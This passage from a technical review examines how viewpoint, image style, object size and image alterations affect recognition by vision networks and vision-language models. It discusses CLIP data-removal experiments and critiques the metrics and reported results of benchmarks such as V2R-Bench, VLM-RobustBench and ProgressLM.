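Bambach, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Inter-Observer Differences in First-Person Object Views using Deep Learning Models*, compared training images from people who were not trying to train a recogniser. Parents and toddlers wore head cameras while they played with 24 toys. The researchers trained a separate VGG16 network on each of 17 people's views, with about 45 pictures per toy. They tested all the networks on the same 3,072 studio photographs, which showed every toy from many sides.

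The networks averaged 61% accuracy, with large differences between people. One person's footage produced a network that recognised the toy snowman in every test photograph, while another's recognised it in 39% and often mistook it for a toy police car. The weaker network seemed to rely on small black-and-white patterns, which both toys have.

People whose pictures of a toy differed more from one another tended to produce better networks. The correlation between accuracy and the average pixel difference between pictures was 0.47, and it was still 0.38 when the researchers compared people on the same toy. (They also write that one measure of diversity predicts 46% of the variance in accuracy. But 0.46 is the correlation, so the share of variance is 0.46², or 21%.)

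This result favours variety partly because the test photographs showed the toys from many sides, which suits a network trained on many sides. A test on new footage from the same person's camera might have favoured that person's habitual views, as in Kacorri and colleagues' comparison. Variety also coincided with other advantages, since accuracy was higher for toys that people had looked at more often and more closely.

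### Personal objects in vision-language models

Training a network on each object takes effort. In *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets*, a 2023 study of a recogniser on smart glasses, blind participants took an average of 222 photographs to train and test it on six objects. Seven of the 12 participants in Hong and colleagues' snack study found taking 30 photographs per object tedious.

Vision-language models can learn to recognise a personal object with most or all of their parameters fixed. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a method that adds a new word for each object, such as "my cup", to the model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the model's internal representation of that word, using yes-or-no questions about the user's photographs and about more than ten views of each similar object. The model answered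 over 95% of new questions correctly for every object. However, the researchers made these questions the same way as the training questions, so the score doesn't measure how well the model would find the cup in a different kitchen.

Newer systems often skip training for individual objects. *Ego* (2026) leaves two earlier methods that require such training out of its comparison, describing them as impractical and consistently less accurate. In *Personalized Object Identification and Localization via In-Context Inference with Vision-Language Models*, Nakamura and Hong (2026) give the model a few reference photographs along with the new picture. The model proposes a box around the most likely object, then checks whether it is the user's. An earlier method assumed that the object was always present, which is unrealistic for someone searching a room for their keys.

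The reference photographs still have to show the features that distinguish the object, but the model does not learn a new classifier from them. This should reduce the risk of it learning the background as a false cue, though a model that compares whole pictures could still wrongly match a new picture to a user's cup because both pictures show the same table. A direct test would change only the background between the reference photographs and the new picture.

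## Very large training sets and vision-language models

Vision-language models can find a user's cup from a few reference photographs because they have already learned from hundreds of millions of other pictures, which developers collect from the web. Models trained on this many pictures do much better than older networks on ObjectNet and on objects in unusual poses.

One explanation is that so much variety makes a model invariant, so it would recognise a mug even from an angle missing from the training set. Another is that almost any test image now resembles some training image. In that case the tests are no longer out-of-distribution, and the model's high scores are weak evidence of how it would perform under a new condition. To test this directly, researchers could remove every overhead picture from the training set, retrain the model and test it on overhead pictures. They have run experiments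 close to this for drawings and paintings, but the experiments on viewpoint and object size have been less close.

### The source of CLIP's robustness

Most of these experiments use CLIP, whose image and text networks learn to give a picture and its caption similar representations. For N pictures with their captions, let s_ij be the similarity between picture i and caption j. Training reduces

−(1/N) Σ_i log( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij/τ) ),

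where τ controls how much small differences in similarity count, and it also reduces the same expression with pictures and captions exchanged. The model thus learns to pick out each picture's caption from among thousands. In testing, it chooses among phrases such as "a photo of a mug" in the same way.

OpenAI's original CLIP learned from 400 million pictures. Its accuracy was only 6 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, compared with 12 points for most networks trained on ImageNet. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. They measured each model's effective robustness,

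ρ = accuracy on the shifted test set − β(accuracy on ImageNet),

where β is the accuracy that ordinary ImageNet networks with the same ImageNet score reach on the shifted set. If a network with 75% on ImageNet usually gets 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that gets 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points. This separates robustness from general accuracy, since better networks usually do better on both sets.

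To test whether captions made CLIP robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with these texts and another on the same photographs with class labels. The network trained with labels was more accurate on ImageNet (48.7% against 31.5%). After accounting for accuracy, the two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP.

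They then kept a more varied set of images and removed most of the language. A CLIP model trained on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. They trained another network on the same photographs without captions, and then on 1.7 million of them with class labels. Software assigned these labels by searching the captions for class names. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

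Fang and colleagues also found that neither the phrases used in testing nor the training objective explained CLIP's robustness. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images alone by showing that training on a random subset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse. Their experiments show that the choice of images matters more than the captions, but they don't isolate diversity, because a more varied collection is also more likely to contain pictures like those in the test.

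### Removing images that resemble the test set

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this second possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed near-duplicates from LAION, a web collection, leaving 200 million pictures, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION picture that was even more similar, so that the remaining web pictures were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's were. They then trained CLIP from scratch.

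| Test set | Web pictures removed | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

A network trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would be expected to score only about 14% on the drawings. Removing the close matches therefore cut CLIP's lead over such a network from about 36 points to 31, so they explain only a small part of the lead.

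The change on ObjectNet is too small to be meaningful, since ObjectNet accuracy varied between 44.1% and 45.3% when Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead removed pictures similar to the other test sets. LAION had few pictures to remove because it was no more similar to ObjectNet overall than ImageNet was. CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet evidently does not depend on near-copies of the test photographs.

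But this does not show that CLIP can recognise objects from new viewpoints or at new sizes. The software measured similarity with CLIP's own internal representations, which reflect an image's content and style as well as its viewpoint. Suppose a test photograph shows a red chair from above in a kitchen. A web picture of a wooden chair from above in a garden might count as less similar to it than an ImageNet photograph of a red chair from the front. The web picture would then stay in the training set, and CLIP could learn from it what chairs look like from above.

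Similarity to the test set mattered more when the researchers removed a large part of the collection. Removing the pictures most like the test images reduced accuracy much faster than removing pictures at random. They also trained a CLIP model on the 100 million pictures most similar to six test sets. It did about as well as one trained on all 200 million, and better than models trained on another selection of 100 million with near-duplicates removed. Matching therefore raised accuracy for a fixed number of images, but the selection used the test images themselves, and it probably also discarded many web pictures that would be of little use for recognising objects under any conditions.

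### Removing a whole style

In the experiment with drawings, CLIP's training set lacked the closest matches but still contained millions of other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove all renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They labelled 19,000 web pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on some of these labels and used them to select 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, from the web collection. They set the classifiers to 98% precision, so a few renditions probably remained. They also removed pictures of the wrong type from the test sets.

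| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP recognised fewer than half as many renditions in the test when its training set contained none. The relative loss stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. However, a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

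The results of the two removal experiments are consistent if we arrange the training images in a grid with classes as rows and styles as columns, like Madan and colleagues' grid of classes and viewpoints. Removing the drawings most similar to the test images leaves fewer images in some cells, whereas removing all renditions empties whole columns. CLIP performed well after the first removal but badly after the second. It may be able to recognise a drawing of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and drawings of cats, but it needs some drawings in its training set.

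Viewpoint may work in the same way. A web collection may have few pictures of kettles from below but many of other objects from that angle. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for other kinds of shift, but they tested only style, and their natural images still included every viewpoint and object size found on the web. Removing the renditions did not reduce effective robustness on ObjectNet and two other sets of photographs, so CLIP's advantage there does not come from the renditions. It could come from photographs with similar viewpoints. Training on web images has not made these models fully invariant to viewpoint, since Ruan and colleagues improved OpenCLIP considerably by fine-tuning it on many views of each object.

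### V2R-Bench

Vision-language models that answer questions combine an image network, often a version of CLIP's, with a large language model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, introduced V2R-Bench to test how changes in an object's position, size, orientation and surroundings affect these models. They generated 428,000 images and tested 21 models, mainly on naming an object from 90 classes and choosing which of eight directions an arrow pointed in.

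GPT-4o correctly named only 27–32% of the objects, depending on which factor varied, and most of the other models named fewer than 10% when position, orientation or surroundings varied. Fan and colleagues studied LLaVA in more detail. Its accuracy fell steeply as objects shrank and levelled off once an object covered about 1% of the image, which they compare to a limit of visual acuity.

The levelling-off may only mean that accuracy had little further to fall. Lost detail probably also contributed to the decline, since an object covering 1% of the image is only about 34 pixels across at LLaVA-1.5's input width of 336 pixels. The result is a reason for caution with small objects, but it doesn't show how much accuracy training on them would recover. Models that can zoom in on the original picture may avoid part of the decline.

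The benchmark's measure of robustness is misleading. One component is a consistency score,

C = 1 − √( (1/N) Σ (M_v − M̄)² ),

where M_v is the model's score on version v of an image and M̄ is its average over all N versions. If M_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers a share p of the versions correctly has C = 1 − √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a model that is right half the time, 0.86 for one that is right 98% of the time, and also 0.86 for one that is right 2% of the time. A model that is always wrong gets a perfect 1.

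The overall robustness score combines consistency, the similarity of a model's answers across versions, and an assessment by another language model. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would also get the maximum score for similarity. One LLaVA-1.6 model named 1.9% of objects correctly when their orientation varied and received a robustness score of 100, the same as GPT-4o, which named 29.8% correctly.

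The published results also contain some unlikely coincidences:

- InternVL-Mono and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, from different developers, have identical accuracies in all eight columns. Another seven models are within two points of them in every column.
- For 13 of the 21 models, accuracy with varied orientation is exactly the same as accuracy with varied surroundings, on both tasks.
- Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D have the same robustness score in seven of eight columns, although Molmo named about four times as many objects when position or orientation varied.
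- LLaVA-1.5 has an accuracy of 39.9% on arrows in varied positions, but a separate breakdown gives 15.3% for the middle of the image and 18.0% for the area around it. An average over positions cannot be higher than both.

Some of these could have innocent explanations, such as reusing the same images for two tests, but they make the rankings unreliable. Most of the models also date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available.

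Fan and colleagues conclude that the problem is the models' architecture rather than their training data, partly because fine-tuning on more varied images helped little. But they also suggest that they had too few of these images, which would make the data part of the problem.

As further evidence, they trained simple classifiers on features from inside the models. With LLaVA-1.5, these classifiers identified 82.6% of arrow directions from the image network's features, but only 11.7% after the features passed through the layers that prepare them for the language model, where guessing would give 12.5%. This suggests that the image network captured the direction and later layers lost it, so training the image network on more arrows would not solve the problem. However, if the main results are right, the complete model identified 40–51% of directions, so the information must have survived in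 a form that the simple classifiers could not use.

### VLM-RobustBench

Newer models do better on ordinary questions and tolerate most mild changes to an image. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general benchmark that depends heavily on the pictures, and 532 harder questions from MMMU-Pro. They altered the images in 133 ways. The nine models in their main comparison answered 85–91% of the MMBench questions correctly with the original images, and about 42% with no image.

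Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the mild alterations lowered the MMBench score by no more than one point. The table shows how many points the models lost on average under some of the strongest alterations.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlargement by a factor of 6) | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
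| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Noise like that in dim light | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| Downsampling (reduction to 15%) | 4.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

Saxena and colleagues describe the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile", but the alterations they group as spatial are very different from one another. Rotation, shear and changes of perspective alter a picture roughly as tilting the camera might. Elastic distortion bends objects out of shape, which moving the camera would not do to a rigid object. Zoom blur and pixelation mainly remove detail.

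Rotation, shear and perspective, the alterations most like a change of camera angle, never appear in the researchers' MMBench lists of the five most harmful alterations for each model at each strength. The fifth-worst strong alteration lowered scores by 5.7 to 12.7 points, depending on the model, so a 30-degree rotation lowered them by no more than that. All these changes are two-dimensional, so they do not test whether a model recognises an object from behind.

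The effect of upsampling is puzzling, since a smoothly enlarged picture contains everything that was in the original. Saxena and colleagues attribute it to traces left by the resizing. Reducing a picture to 15% of its size should damage its detail at least as much, yet it lowered scores by only 5 to 10 points. The software may have cropped the enlarged picture back to its original dimensions. With a factor of 6, this would leave only 1/36 of the scene, which would explain the errors.

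Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and mirroring them lowered scores by 6.9. Some of this drop may come from the questions rather than the models. If a question asks which of two people is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer, but the benchmark still uses the old one. Turning a picture upside down can also make its text harder to read.

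Brightness and compression mattered less. Strong JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one point. Multiplying all pixel values by 0.1 lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL models by 4.0 points. This dimming corresponds to about 1/160 of the original light under the brightness curve used in *DarkQA* (0.1^2.2 ≈ 0.006), but it doesn't add the noise found in photos taken in real darkness.

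Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels and then smooths them. Unusually, its mildest setting did the most harm, with an average drop of 8.1 points, perhaps because stronger smoothing hides the shuffled pixels. Shuffled pixels are rare in ordinary photographs, so a model may have had little chance to learn from them, whereas web collections contain many dim and compressed pictures. This explanation would fit the results for drawings, but Saxena and colleagues did not examine the training data.

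### Matching views between a demonstration and a new picture

A vision-language model can also receive reference images together with a question. The match that matters is then between the conditions of the reference images and the new picture, rather than between those of the training and test sets. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared matched and mismatched viewpoints. Models received a series of images showing a robot completing a task, such as taking a pumpkin out of a pot, and one further image from partway through the task. They had to estimate what percentage of the task was complete in the further image, which was taken from either the same camera position as the demonstration or a different one.

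In the table, a lower error is better. The rank correlation measures whether the model puts the stages of a task in the right order, and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Error, same view | Error, different view | Rank correlation, same view | Rank correlation, different view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.8 | 21.1 | 84.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 | 88.3 | 77.8 |
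| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 | 30.9 | 83.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.2 | 33.4 | 43.0 | 28.9 |
| ProgressLM-3B | 10.3 | 15.2 | 93.5 | 88.8 |

All six models estimated progress more accurately when the views matched. GPT-5 ordered the stages equally well from a different view, so it could still follow the task, but its percentages were less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost much of its ability to order them, while the newer and smaller Qwen3-VL-32B lost much less. The task requires more than recognising objects, and the two groups of images may differ in difficulty for reasons other than viewpoint, which might explain why GPT-5-mini ordered the stages better from a different view.

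Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 45,000 examples from other robot tasks to make ProgressLM-3B. Training greatly reduced the model's error on both same-view and different-view questions, but the gap between them did not shrink (4.2 points before training, 4.9 after). The gap in rank correlation did narrow, from 14.1 to 4.7 points. The trained model also wrongly declared 11.7% of the different-view questions unanswerable, compared with 0.1% of the same-view ones. If the error score excludes these questions, the true gap may be wider.

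They also tried changing only the instructions, telling models to first find the most similar step in the demonstration and then judge whether the new image came before or after it. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, this lowered the error on different views from 30.9 to 25.5 but raised it on matching views from 16.8 to 21.8.
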